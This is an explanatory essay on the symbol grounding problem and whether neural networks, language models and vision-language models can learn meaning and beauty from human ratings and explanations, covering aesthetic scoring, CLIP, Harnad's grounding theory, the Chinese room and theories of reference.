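# Can machines learn meaning and beauty from human explanations? The symbol grounding problem and aesthetic understanding

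## What would it mean for a machine to learn beauty from explanations?

A symbol is a sign, such as a word, whose shape has no built-in link to what it stands for. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols can be about anything unless an outside interpreter supplies the connection. Aesthetic understanding is the ability to tell beautiful things from dull ones, with some grasp of what makes the difference. Both subjects are relevant to current artificial intelligence because engineers train machines on huge quantities of people's words, including explanations of why they find something beautiful. Researchers disagree about what the machines can get from those words.

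Members of a photography website might give a photograph of a sunset over a beach an average score of 7.8 out of 10. One of them might write, "It is beautiful because the wet sand repeats the orange of the sky, and the one dark boat gives the eye somewhere to rest." The score is a label, the bare answer attached to a training example, and the comment is an explanation, a person's account of why the example has that label.

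The photograph is invented, but its score of 7.8 is realistic. In *NIMA*, Talebi and Milanfar (2017) trained networks on AVA, a collection of about 255,000 contest photographs in which some 200 amateur photographers had scored each picture from 1 to 10. AVA's average score is about 5.5, so 7.8 is very good. One real photograph, from a contest named "Extreme super moon", averaged 7.84. Its scores had a standard deviation of 2.08, so a fair number of voters scored it much lower.

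### What a network does with the score

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. The review article *Deep learning* (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015) compares them to knobs on a machine. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs come close to the answers people have supplied.

The sunset photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers that record the colour of each pixel. The network multiplies and adds these numbers to produce a prediction, say 5.8. The training program compares the prediction with the label and finds an error of 2.0, or 4.0 if it squares the error, as many programs do. It then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would make the error larger or smaller, and moves each weight a little in the direction that makes it smaller. Given the same photograph again, the network might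 output 5.9. As the program repeats this process over many thousands of pictures, adjustments that help with only one picture tend to cancel out, while adjustments that help with many accumulate.

Talebi and Milanfar wanted the spread of opinion as well as its average. They took networks already trained to recognise objects, replaced the last layer with ten outputs, one for each possible score, and trained the result to predict what share of voters chose each score. This needs an error measure that takes account of order, since guessing 7 when the voters said 8 is a smaller mistake than guessing 2. Theirs works on running totals. Let C(k) be the share of voters who gave a score of k or less, and Ĉ(k) the network's estimate of that share. The error is then

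√[ (1/10) × Σ (C(k) − Ĉ(k))² ], summed over k from 1 to 10.

If every voter gave the sunset an 8, a network that put all its probability on 7 would have an error of about 0.32, and one that put it all on 2 would have an error of about 0.77.

Nothing in this procedure refers to sand, boats or light. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) note in *Deep Learning for AI* that a label picking out one of N categories conveys at most log₂(N) bits of information on average. For ten possible scores, that is about 3.3 bits. A full histogram of votes holds more information, but still only about how people voted. The network has to find which features of the picture earned the votes, and it may rely on features that no voter would give as a reason, as long as they correlate with high scores in the training pictures.

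### What a language model does with the sentence

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. It learns through the same loop as before of predicting, measuring the error and adjusting the weights, but now it predicts the next token.

Suppose the model has received "It is beautiful because the wet sand repeats the orange of the". It outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.3 for "sunset" and 0.2 for "sky". The sentence in the training data continues with "sky". The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, here −ln(0.2), or about 1.6. The training program then changes the weights to make the correct token more probable in that context and the others less probable (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023, *The Vector Grounding Problem*). If the probability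 of "sky" rises to 0.25, the error falls to about 1.4. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens (*Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, 2026), so a model that improves token by token also gives the whole explanation a higher probability of being written.

A text-only model is trained on text, with no images, sounds or actions, so it never receives the photograph, however many times the sentence appears in its training. Its error in predicting the word "sky" would be the same if the sand in the picture had been grey.

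The model picks up more than turns of phrase, because having registered that skies go orange in the evening and that wet surfaces reflect helps it predict well across billions of sentences. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) makes the general point that many useful abilities can be framed as problems of predicting the next token. Completing "The colour of wet sand at sunset is usually" is such a problem, and a model can only get it right reliably if something in its weights tracks the regularity. How far such regularities can take a model that has never perceived anything has long been disputed.

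### Embeddings

The model represents each token as an embedding, a list of often thousands of numbers that can be pictured as a position in a space with that many dimensions. The positions start out random, and training adjusts them along with all the other weights. Tokens that appear in similar contexts end up close together. Bengio and his co-authors give the example of "Tuesday" and "Thursday". If their embeddings are very similar, they affect the rest of the network in very similar ways, so what the model has learned about one carries over to the other without further training. "Sunset" and "sunrise" should also end up close together, because they appear in similar contexts.

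Unlike a word's spelling, the position of its embedding is not arbitrary, which matters for the grounding debate. Another language spells "sunset" with quite different letters, but, as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, the embedding's position comes from patterns in how people use the word. Those are still patterns among words, however. Closeness between embeddings is also a loose guide to meaning. "Ugly" fits into many of the same sentences as "beautiful", so a model that used only the words that appear around each one could easily place the two near each other.

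### Joining pictures to captions

Images can have embeddings too, and a vision-language model is trained on images and text together to relate image embeddings to text embeddings. The best-known method is CLIP, which OpenAI used to train models on 400 million images and the texts that accompanied them on the internet (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*).

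CLIP has two networks. One turns an image into an embedding, and the other turns a text into an embedding of the same length. The training program compares the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If each embedding had only two numbers, the sunset photograph might be at (0.8, 0.6) and its caption at (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, a close match. A caption about a bowl of soup at (−0.6, 0.8) gives −0.48 + 0.48 = 0.

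Training proceeds in batches. With a batch of three pairs, say the sunset, the soup and a dog, there are nine ways to put an image with a text, three of which occurred in the data. The program adjusts both networks to raise the similarity for those three and lower it for the other six. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch had over a billion wrong pairings. *Generative Models* (2026) stresses that the program only ever checks which text belongs to which image.

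The researchers had first tried a more ambitious task, training a model to produce the exact words of each caption. Exact words are hard to predict because people write all sorts of things next to a picture. The model learned to recognise objects three times more slowly than a cruder one that predicted only which words the caption contained, in any order. Training the cruder model to match whole texts with whole images instead made it another four times as efficient.

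Because of that shortcut, CLIP needs to take from an explanation only what helps to distinguish its picture from the others in the batch, which may or may not be what makes the picture beautiful. Suppose the boat sentence is the sunset's caption. If the other pictures show soup and a dog, the words "sand" and "sky" are enough to find the sunset, and the clause about giving the eye somewhere to rest is unnecessary. A batch of thousands may include several other sunsets, and then the boat helps to identify the right one.

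CLIP can match text to pictures but cannot write text. Most current large vision-language models can, and *LRCP* (2026) describes their common design. An image encoder produces embeddings of the picture, a small network called a projector converts them into the format of the language model's tokens, and the language model receives these visual tokens together with the user's request. CLIP is still widely used as the image encoder, according to *CLIP Tricks You* (2026). In *LatentLens* (2026), researchers froze both the image encoder and the language model and trained only a three-layer projector between them, on long captions averaging 167 words. They could interpret most of the resulting visual tokens, even when the image encoder had been trained without text. What a network has learned from pictures alone can apparently be matched to words afterwards, which is encouraging for the idea that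 a learner might perceive first and receive explanations later.

However, these models are again trained to predict the next token, which is a reason for caution. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) observes that this goal does not reward preserving the image content that the visual tokens initially carried. If "the wet sand repeats the orange of the sky" is a likely sentence about any beach at dusk, a model can predict it well while making little use of the particular image it was given.

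### Four things that "learning beauty" can mean

For a machine, learning beauty could mean at least four different achievements, and people often present evidence for one as evidence for another.

A machine might predict people's verdicts. Given the sunset, it outputs a rating near 7.8. This is easy to test, and machines have had a lot of success at it. *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics* (Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues, 2024) tested networks that had learned from images alone, with no text or beauty ratings. It used a simple linear formula to predict people's average ratings of 900 pictures from the networks' internal numbers. The best network accounted for about 75% of the explainable variance, which is the variation in ratings that a perfect predictor could account for, given how far raters agree.

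Learning beauty might mean learning to use the word "beautiful" correctly. In one way this takes more than predicting the scores people give photographs, because using the word has implications. Someone who calls a sunset beautiful has given a reason to look at it and contradicts a friend who calls it hideous. People also apply the word to proofs, voices and acts of kindness, where photographs wouldn't help. In another way it takes less, since a competent speaker can find a picture beautiful that voters gave a 4. A text-only model may handle many of these connections well and still be unable to sort photographs by beauty, while a score predictor may sort them without using the word.

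The machine might know why the sunset is beautiful. The sentence about the boat is weak evidence of this, because a model could produce it for a beach with no boat. Better evidence would be that the machine's judgement depends on what its reasons mention. If someone painted out the boat, the judgement should change in the way the explanation implies. By that standard, some people may not know why they like what they like either.

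A machine might also experience the sunset as beautiful. Conwell and colleagues open their paper by asking how much of a sunset's beauty your friends would experience through your words, and they conclude that the computations of perception may be a sufficient foundation for the experience. Their data support a narrower claim, that networks trained on images contain the information needed to predict the ratings. No correlation with ratings can show whether anything in those networks resembles enjoyment, since a picture editor can know which sunsets readers will like without enjoying them. Whether a network could experience anything depends on which view of consciousness is right, and that is disputed. The question of whether explanations can teach beauty is therefore mainly about verdicts, words and reasons, which can be tested.

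### Sense and reference

Meaning also has separable parts. A bright point often appears in the west just after sunset, and people call it the evening star. At other times of year, a bright point appears in the east before dawn, and people call it the morning star. Both are the planet Venus. The two phrases have the same reference, the thing in the world they stand for, but they differ in sense, which is roughly the way each presents that thing. Someone can understand both phrases and still be surprised to learn that they refer to the same planet.

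Text contains a lot of information relevant to sense. It connects "evening star" with dusk, the west and brightness, just as it connects "bachelor" with "unmarried". Coelho Mollo and Millière call these connections between words relational grounding. They distinguish it from referential grounding, which connects a representation to the thing in the world it stands for, as the word "Paris" or a map of Paris is connected to the city. They also distinguish grounding from understanding, because a system's internal states might be about Venus even if the system understands nothing.

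"Beautiful" is harder to ground than "evening star." The evening star is Venus, and one can point a telescope at it. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether "beautiful" refers to a feature of the photograph, a response in the people who look at it, or some relation between the two, so it is less clear what a machine would have to be connected to.

This raises two separate questions. The first is whether words tied only to other words can have meaning. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised this problem in 1990 about programs that manipulate symbols by rule, and it now arises for text-only models. The second is whether explanations can teach a concept such as beauty to a learner that already perceives. Answering one does not settle the other. A vision-language model already has the photograph, so the boat sentence only has to direct it to something in the picture that the 7.8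 does not identify. And even if text alone were enough for "sunset" to refer to sunsets, it could still be true that nobody, human or machine, learns what is beautiful about a sunset by being told.

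## What is the symbol grounding problem?

The symbol grounding problem grew out of an argument about whether a computer that gives the right answers must also understand them. In the 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. Given a story about a man who orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying, such a program could answer that he did not eat it, although the story never mentions this. Some researchers claimed that the program literally understood the story. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, tried to refute them with a thought experiment known as the Chinese room.

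The philosopher John Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself alone in a locked room. People pass him sheets of Chinese writing, and an English rulebook tells him how to match the characters by their shapes and which characters to pass back. He doesn't know that the sheets contain stories and questions, or that he is passing back answers nobody outside can tell from a native speaker's. He is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program that answers questions in Chinese, and he still doesn't understand a word of the language. Searle concluded that running the program can't be enough to make the computer understand Chinese either.

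One objection, the systems reply, is that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese, even though Searle, who is only part of it, does not. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know that any of the characters had to do with hamburgers. His opponents can say that the memorised program might understand Chinese without his noticing. He thinks this assumes what they need to prove, but his own argument also depends on an intuition that nothing in him could understand Chinese if he does not.

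### The Chinese dictionary

Harnad (1990) asked in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* where the symbols in such a program could get their meaning. He used "symbol system" in a strict sense, to mean a set of tokens with arbitrary shapes, such as marks on paper or states of a computer, and explicit rules for combining them. The rules work only on the shapes, yet people can consistently interpret the whole system as being about something. A payroll program fits this description, but a thermostat does not, because it contains no statement of the temperature rule it appears to follow.

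Suppose you want to learn Chinese and all you have is a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. You look up a word and find characters you can't read. You look those up and find more. Because the dictionary has a finite number of words and defines each one with others, you must eventually come back to characters you have already looked up, still not knowing what any of them means. Harnad compares this search to a merry-go-round.

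Harnad thinks the task is difficult but perhaps possible for someone who already has a language. Codebreakers have deciphered ancient scripts in roughly this way, using their own language and their knowledge of what people tend to write about. He thinks the task is impossible for someone who has to learn Chinese as a first language, and that a machine with only symbols is in this position. He adds in a note that access to the whole of Chinese literature would not help. The note matters more now than in 1990, because engineers train text-only models on something very like that.

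Harnad requires that the meaning of symbols be intrinsic to the system that uses them. Words in a book get their meaning from readers, and he calls such meaning parasitic. A reader's thoughts have meaning without anyone else interpreting them, so a theory that thinking is only symbol manipulation must leave something out. The requirement applies to theories of the mind, and Harnad says that an engineer who only wants a machine to perform well has no reason to insist on it. A program that sorts holiday photographs by predicted score could be useful even if the scores meant nothing to it.

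### How Harnad's aim differs from Searle's

Harnad used Searle's Chinese room as his opening example but drew a more hopeful lesson from it. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that Searle's criticism covers both neural networks and programs that manipulate symbols by rule, while Harnad's covers only the rule-based programs, and that Harnad thinks the problem has a solution.

They disagree most clearly about robots. Some of Searle's critics suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera and moving limbs. Searle replied that this would only give him more Chinese symbols to match. Some would come from the camera and others would go to the motors, but he wouldn't know that and would understand no more than before.

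Harnad (2024) explains in *Language Writ Large* why he thinks the argument fails at this point. Searle can take the place of a computer that only exchanges text, because the same program can run on many kinds of hardware, including a person with a rulebook. But seeing and moving are physical processes, so Searle can't take the place of a camera or an arm by following rules. He would be only one component of the robot, so his failure to understand would not settle whether the whole robot understands. The systems reply is therefore stronger for a robot than for the original room, because Searle can't become the whole robot by memorising rules.

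### From horses to zebras

Defenders of the symbolic theory say that symbols get their meaning when the system has the right connection to the world. Harnad agrees but thinks that the right connection is nearly all of what needs explaining. Connecting a camera to a machine does not enable it to identify which parts of the scene "horse" applies to. His own proposal has three levels, and only the last uses symbols.

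The lowest level consists of iconic representations, which are internal copies of the patterns that things cast on the senses, such as the shape a horse casts on the retina. A creature can judge whether two horses look alike by laying one icon over another and registering the difference. It still can't tell that they are horses, because horses cast countless shapes, depending on distance, angle and posture, and some are very close to the shapes cast by donkeys.

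Identifying horses requires a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from the things a creature might confuse with them. Some feature detectors may be inborn, but evolution could not have prepared people for every category they might need, so Harnad thinks people learn most categories by sorting. The learner guesses, finds out whether the guess was right, and adjusts. Harnad suggested neural networks as a natural mechanism for this learning, and the networks that recognise objects in photographs learn in roughly this way.

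The learner can now attach the name "horse" to the category, although a name that someone merely utters whenever a horse appears isn't yet a word with a full meaning. It has to combine with other names to make statements. Suppose the learner has also learned to pick out stripes. Then a symbolic representation can introduce a category that the learner has never met:

zebra = horse + stripes

Someone who learns the word "horse" by perceiving and sorting horses grounds it directly. A word can also be grounded indirectly, through a description made of words that are already grounded. For example, someone who has seen horses and stripes but never a zebra could, in principle, recognise one on the first encounter if told that a zebra is a horse with stripes. The word "zebra" is then connected to the world through "horse" and "stripes".

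The formula is inexact, since it also fits a white pony painted with black stripes. But Harnad doesn't need definitions to be perfect. He borrows an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which people first use "gold" for a shiny yellow metal and later discover fool's gold, which is also shiny and yellow. They then need better features, but the first ones were good enough to start with. Harnad also doesn't claim that "horse" itself has to be learned directly, only that some words do.

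Indirect grounding allows people to learn from explanations. A description can teach a new concept without trial and error, but only if the learner already has the concepts it combines. *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, 2014), which Harnad co-authored, gives the example of a starving person who finds edible mushrooms growing among very similar-looking poisonous toadstools. Someone who knows the difference can say that the striped grey ones are poisonous. That sentence may save the person's life, but it is useless to anyone who can't tell stripes from spots. Descriptions can also convey concepts of things that nobody can perceive. The paper's invented example is a "peekaboo-unicorn", a one-horned horse that vanishes whenever anyone looks at it or points an instrument at it. The definition is intelligible even though nobody could learn the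 word by sorting examples.

### How many words need direct grounding?

If descriptions can teach so many words, a learner might need to learn only a few from experience. The following invented dictionary has six words. It takes small grammatical words such as "not" and "of" as given, because they do not name categories of things.

| Word | Definition | Words the learner must know first |
|---|---|---|
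| light | not dark | dark |
| dark | without light | light |
| sun | the light of the day | light, day |
| day | when there is sun | sun |
| evening | between day and dark | day, dark |
| sunset | the sun in the evening | sun, evening |

No other definition uses "sunset", so someone who knows the other five words can learn it from its definition, and we can remove it. Once "sunset" is gone, no remaining definition uses "evening", so we can remove that too. We have to stop there, because each of the four words left helps to define another. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues call the words that remain the Kernel.

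A learner can start with fewer words than the Kernel contains. "Light" and "dark" are defined in terms of each other, as are "sun" and "day", so a learner who knows neither word in a pair can't learn either from the dictionary. The learner needs at least one word from each pair, and two words are enough. Someone who has learned "light" and "day" from experience can look up "dark" and "sun", then "evening", and finally "sunset". "Light" and "sun" would also work, as would "dark" with either "sun" or "day". The paper calls each of these smallest sets a MinSet.

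The same reasoning works for a dictionary of any size. We can draw an arrow from each word to every word it helps to define. A set of known words is enough to learn the rest from their definitions if and only if it includes at least one word from every loop of arrows. The learner can't learn any word in a loop that contains no known word, because each definition depends on a word in the same loop. If every loop contains a known word, the unknown words form no loops among themselves, so at least one of them is defined entirely by known words. The learner looks that one up, and the same argument then applies to the words that are left.

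Finding a smallest set is much harder in a real dictionary. For graphs in general, the running time of every known method grows exponentially with the size of the graph. The researchers found a smallest set for each of two learners' dictionaries. For the two larger dictionaries, several days of computing produced sets close to the minimum.

| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest set found |
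|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 (near-minimum) |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 (near-minimum) |

In each case the smallest set is about 1.5% of the words or slightly less. Kernel words also tend to be more common, and people tend to learn them younger. That fits the idea that children learn their first words from experience and build on them, but it doesn't prove it, because the differences are modest and common words are likely to be learned early anyway.

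These figures show how many words a learner needs to avoid getting stuck in the dictionary, but such a learner would not necessarily understand everything in it. The analysis used only the first meaning of each word, ignored grammar, and counted a word as learned once the learner knew the words in its definition. One of the paper's examples defines an apple as a round red fruit, but a learner with only that definition couldn't tell apples from cherries. The researchers say that real learners almost certainly mix definitions with further experience throughout their lives.

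### Is "beautiful" like "zebra"?

Suppose we add two entries to the toy dictionary, "beautiful: lovely" and "lovely: beautiful". They form a new loop, and the smallest set grows from two words to three. Knowing all about light, day and sunsets would not help anyone work out what either new word means from these definitions.

A better definition of "beautiful" might be "pleasing to the eye". This avoids the circularity, but the reader has to know what "pleasing" means, and that word names a kind of feeling. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues discuss a similar case, *Schadenfreude*, which English speakers can define as glee at another's misfortune. The definition works for someone who already knows what glee is, and they suggest teaching "glee" by pointing to people who look and act gleeful and to people who don't. One could presumably teach "pleasing" the same way. But "pleasing to the eye" is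 still a poor guide to beauty, because it fits a neatly stacked cupboard, which few people would call beautiful, and leaves out music and proofs.

The alternative is to learn the word from instances. The same paper suggests that people could learn "beautiful", "good" and "true" from positive and negative examples, although it describes all three as fairly abstract. Learning this way requires feedback on whether each example was sorted correctly. Someone who eats a toadstool after mistaking it for an edible mushroom becomes ill, regardless of other people's opinions. When people judge the beauty of a sunset, the only feedback is whether others agree, and the contest voters in AVA often disagreed with each other.

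Beautiful things may also have no feature in common. A sunset, a voice and an act of kindness can all be beautiful without looking or sounding alike. Philosophers have raised the same difficulty for more ordinary words, such as Wittgenstein's example, "game". Harnad replied in 1990 that nobody had yet searched properly for the common features, and that purely sensory categories must have some because people can reliably sort things into them. He allowed that more abstract categories might be represented symbolically, built from sensory categories but with no sensory feature of their own. "Beautiful" seems to fall somewhere between the two. On the most plausible reading of his theory, people learn it from both instances and descriptions, starting with some instances. Explanations could then refine the concept and extend it to new cases, but nobody has a formula for beauty comparable to "horse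 + stripes" for zebras.

### Objections and rival solutions

Harnad's proposal relies on people to tell the learner which guesses are right. In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Taddeo and Floridi (2005) argue that this help disqualifies it as a solution, because a solution must show how a machine could develop meanings from scratch. The machine may start with computing power, sensors and learning procedures, but not with any meanings, and nobody who already has meanings may supply them later. Taddeo and Floridi call this the zero semantical commitment condition.

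To show that Harnad's model relies on meaning supplied by people, Taddeo and Floridi imagine a machine called PERC, which has a video camera and is supposed to arrive at the category "quadruped animal". If people train its network by choosing examples and correcting its answers, the category comes from those people. If the network looks for patterns without labels, people still have to build in the biases that guide it and check whether the patterns make sense. Taddeo and Floridi reviewed eight proposed solutions, including Harnad's, and concluded that all of them bring in meaning from outside the machine.

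The condition may be too strict for anything to satisfy. Müller (2015) argues in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* that nothing can satisfy it, not even the solution its inventors offered in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*. It seems to exclude children, who have inborn perceptual biases and learn "horse" from adults who already know the word. It certainly excludes learning beauty from explanations, since the explanations come from people who already have the concept. A machine that learned this way would not show how meaning can arise from nothing, but it might still have learned something about beauty.

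According to the survey *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015), Luc Steels, who studies language in robots, titled a paper "The symbol grounding problem has been solved". He based this claim on robots that invent shared words by playing naming games. Two robots look at the same scene. The speaker chooses an object, finds a category that separates it from the other objects, and says a word for it, making one up if it has none. The hearer points to the object it associates with the word. If that is the wrong object, the speaker indicates the right one and the hearer adjusts. After many rounds, the robots share a vocabulary that no programmer wrote, and each word is connected to objects through the robots' own cameras and categories. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) reports that Steels considered the problem solved only to some extent and went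 on to ask how machines could build networks of meaning on their own.

Steels's experiments don't fully meet Taddeo and Floridi's standard, because people designed the game and decided what counts as success. But they are good evidence that machines can link words to visible things without a person interpreting each word. It is harder to see how the game would work for beauty. Pointing can show which object "wabaku" refers to. If a robot applied a word to a whole sunset, pointing would show the other robot which scene it meant, but not what in the scene made the word apply.

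A more radical objection is that the problem rests on a mistaken view of meaning. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* calls it ill-posed because it inherits the assumption that thinking is the manipulation of symbols inside a system. On that assumption, symbols start out unconnected to the world, so something has to connect them. If words instead develop through perception and dealings with other people, they are connected from the start. This is a fair criticism of the theory Harnad was attacking, and he could accept most of it, since he also thinks symbols have to grow out of perception. It helps less with text-only models, which do start with only words.

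*How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) objects more narrowly that Harnad explains how symbols connect to physical things but does not try to explain aboutness in general. The article finds no proposal that does. This gap matters for "beautiful", which may not name a physical feature.

### Harnad on language models

Harnad has since applied his argument to language models by comparing two versions of the Turing test. In the original version, which he calls T2, a machine passes if its conversation is indistinguishable from a person's. In the robotic version, T3, the machine must also be indistinguishable from a person in what it can do with the things it talks about. For example, it must be able to recognise a horse and walk round it, as well as discuss it.

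In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (December 2025), Harnad classes language models as T2 systems and describes their success as cheating, because they draw on an enormous amount of text by people whose words are grounded. He compares this text to a superhuman set of crib notes. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, to whom he is responding, argue that such models get round the grounding problem without solving it. Harnad goes further and denies that the models can ground words even indirectly, because a definition connects a new word to the world only through words the learner has already connected. He estimates that a learner needs at least perhaps 1,000 such words to start with, and thinks that a language model doesn't have even those.

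This is harder to defend given his 1990 paper, where he said that neural networks escape the symbol grounding problem as long as they are not meant to be symbol systems, because their internal patterns do not combine according to formal rules. Language models are neural networks, and their embeddings, unlike the spellings of words, are not arbitrary. Harnad can reply with his note about Chinese literature, since everything a text-only model receives is still text. But in that note he asserts that no amount of text would be enough and gives no separate argument for it. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat the grounding of neural networks as a new question, the vector grounding problem.

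A vision-language model receives pictures, but that wouldn't satisfy Harnad either. In 1990 he set movement aside, assuming that his account of the senses would also apply to it. By 2025 he was calling movement critical, because he argued that knowing a category means being able to do the right thing with its members. This is easier to accept for mushrooms, which people can eat or leave alone, than for sunsets, which people can do little with except look at.

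Even a robot that passed T3 might lack part of what people mean by understanding. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad notes that it feels like something to understand a sentence, and he treats this feeling as a separate problem from grounding. He thinks ChatGPT has neither grounding nor the feeling, but he admits that nobody knows why a fully grounded robot would need the feeling as well. He is also surprised by how much ChatGPT can do without either.

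For a description to teach someone a new concept, its words must be grounded in the learner, but Harnad says they need not be grounded in the source, which may be a dictionary or a language model. A text-only model could therefore write that the wet sand repeats the orange of the sky, and a person who has seen sand and sky could learn from it what to look for. If Harnad is right, the model itself could read that sentence any number of times without learning what to look for.

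## Can a model trained only on text refer to things in the world?

Harnad's theory requires at least some words to be grounded directly, so he denies that a text-only model has grounded words. Meaning has a different source in other theories, some of which imply that a text-only model already refers to things it has never encountered.

Suppose a text-only model writes, "A sunset over wet sand is beautiful because the sand repeats the orange of the sky." Any reader can interpret this sentence, but would "sand" refer to sand even if nobody read it? The answer may differ from word to word, since sand is a material, orange is a way things look, and philosophers disagree about what "beautiful" refers to.

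### The octopus on the cable

The best-known argument that a model trained only on text refers to nothing comes from the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow others. It then cuts the cable and starts answering both castaways itself. If one of them mentions a fine evening on the beach, the octopus might reply with a sentence about the sunset. It has probably crawled over sand, but nothing connects the signal for "sand" with the sand it has touched.

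Bender and Koller thought that the castaways would eventually detect the octopus. For example, it would have no sensible answer if they asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that current language models often answer such questions plausibly, so in their retelling the castaways may never notice the switch. The argument then rests on the intuition that the octopus's signals mean nothing until a castaway interprets them.

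That intuition may confuse understanding with reference. The octopus clearly doesn't understand the messages, but neither does a courier who can't read the letter he carries, and the words in the letter still refer. Unlike the courier, the octopus composes new messages, and whether the words in those messages refer depends on what reference requires.

### What a learner could get from assertions

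Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) gave the sceptical case a mathematical form in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They considered text containing assertions, which are statements that two expressions have the same value. Programmers use these to test their code. A line might assert that 2 + 3 equals 5, and the program stops with an error if it doesn't. A large collection of working code is therefore a partial record of which expressions are equal. In prose, "The evening star is Venus" similarly states that two expressions refer to the same thing.

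The learner in their proof has a great advantage over any real language model. It can check whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, as many times as needed, and always get the right answer. But it never receives the values themselves. Its task is to assign representations to expressions so that two expressions have the same representation exactly when they have the same meaning.

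If every expression has the same value wherever it appears, the learner can succeed. To represent an expression, it goes through all possible expressions in a fixed order and uses the first one with the same value. If "5" comes before "4 + 1" and "2 + 3", it becomes the representation of all three. The search always ends, because the learner will eventually reach the expression itself if it finds no earlier match.

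The problem arises when an expression's value depends on context, as the value of x does in a program. Two expressions might have the same value in the first million contexts the learner checks and differ in the next. The learner has to stop checking at some point, so it can't rule this out. Merrill and colleagues proved that for some classes of language, no computable procedure always succeeds.

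This result rules out only perfect success across every context in specially constructed languages, which people presumably couldn't achieve either. It doesn't show that a model must get "sand" badly wrong. But real text is a much worse source than the text assumed in the proof, because writers make mistakes and rarely state what everyone knows.

Even the favourable half of the result does not establish reference. A learner that succeeded would treat "5" and "2 + 3" as equivalent, but nothing would connect either expression to the number five. Similarly, a model might work out that "sunset" and "the going down of the sun" are equivalent, but this would not settle whether either phrase is about the sun.

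### Meaning as a word's role

On a conceptual-role theory, meaning consists of relations of this kind. A word's meaning is the part it plays in a system's thinking: what leads to it, what follows from it and what it rules out. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning in this way. Because a role depends on how internal states relate to each other, they think that finding out what a model's words mean requires examining those states, not just knowing its training data and objective.

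On this theory, a text-only model can learn a good part of what the sunset sentence means. If the model's state for "sunset" makes "dusk" and "long shadows" more likely and "the sunset woke us at six in the morning" less likely, the model has captured a good part of the role that the word plays for people. It can also learn a fair part of the role of "beautiful" by connecting the word with praise, reasons and disagreement. But some of that role lies outside language, because people who find a sunset beautiful also stop walking, keep looking and call someone over to see it.

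The usual objection is that a word's internal role in a model doesn't determine what the word refers to. A variation on a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam involves a distant planet exactly like Earth, where people write exactly the same texts about their own sun. Engineers there train a model on those texts, and it has the same weights as ours, so every internal role is the same in both models. But if the models' words refer at all, "the sun" should refer to our sun in our model and to a different star in theirs, so something other than internal roles must help determine reference.

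Setting aside duplicate planets, a rich enough web of relations might fit only one part of the world. Researchers can often map the embeddings of words onto the embeddings of images with a simple formula, which suggests that the two have a similar structure. *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* (2023), a conference talk, argues that such a match is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Similarly, a map of Paris can be very inaccurate and still be a map of Paris, and a floor plan of one house may fit another house perfectly without being a plan of it.

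Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that roles may be enough for logical words such as "and", because these, unlike "sand", don't stand for anything in the world. Piantadosi and Hill could reply that reference is only one aspect of meaning, as their title suggests. Their theory may then be right about much of what the model's words mean without showing that any of them refers.

### Words with a history

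Other philosophers argue that a word's history determines what it refers to. Many people know of Giuseppe Peano only as the mathematician who discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, though Richard Dedekind discovered them first. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that people who repeat this mistake are still talking about Peano and saying something false about him. Their use of the name goes back through books and teachers to people who knew Peano, and this chain determines who the name refers to, even if everything they believe about him is wrong.

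Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) apply this idea to machines in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*. The strings in a model's training text have histories, because people wrote them to talk about things. The word "sand" in the sunset sentence comes from millions of uses by people who had walked on sand, so it may refer to sand regardless of what happens inside the model. According to Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, the philosopher Steffen Koch has developed a similar argument for proper names and some related terms. On this approach, the model's word "beautiful" also refers to whatever the human word refers to, even if nobody has settled what that is.

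The main objection is that a model may lack the intentions that reference requires. Kripke held that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the people they got it from. Someone who hears about Napoleon and gives the name to a cat has started a new chain. If a model has no intentions, the old chain may break when the word enters the training data.

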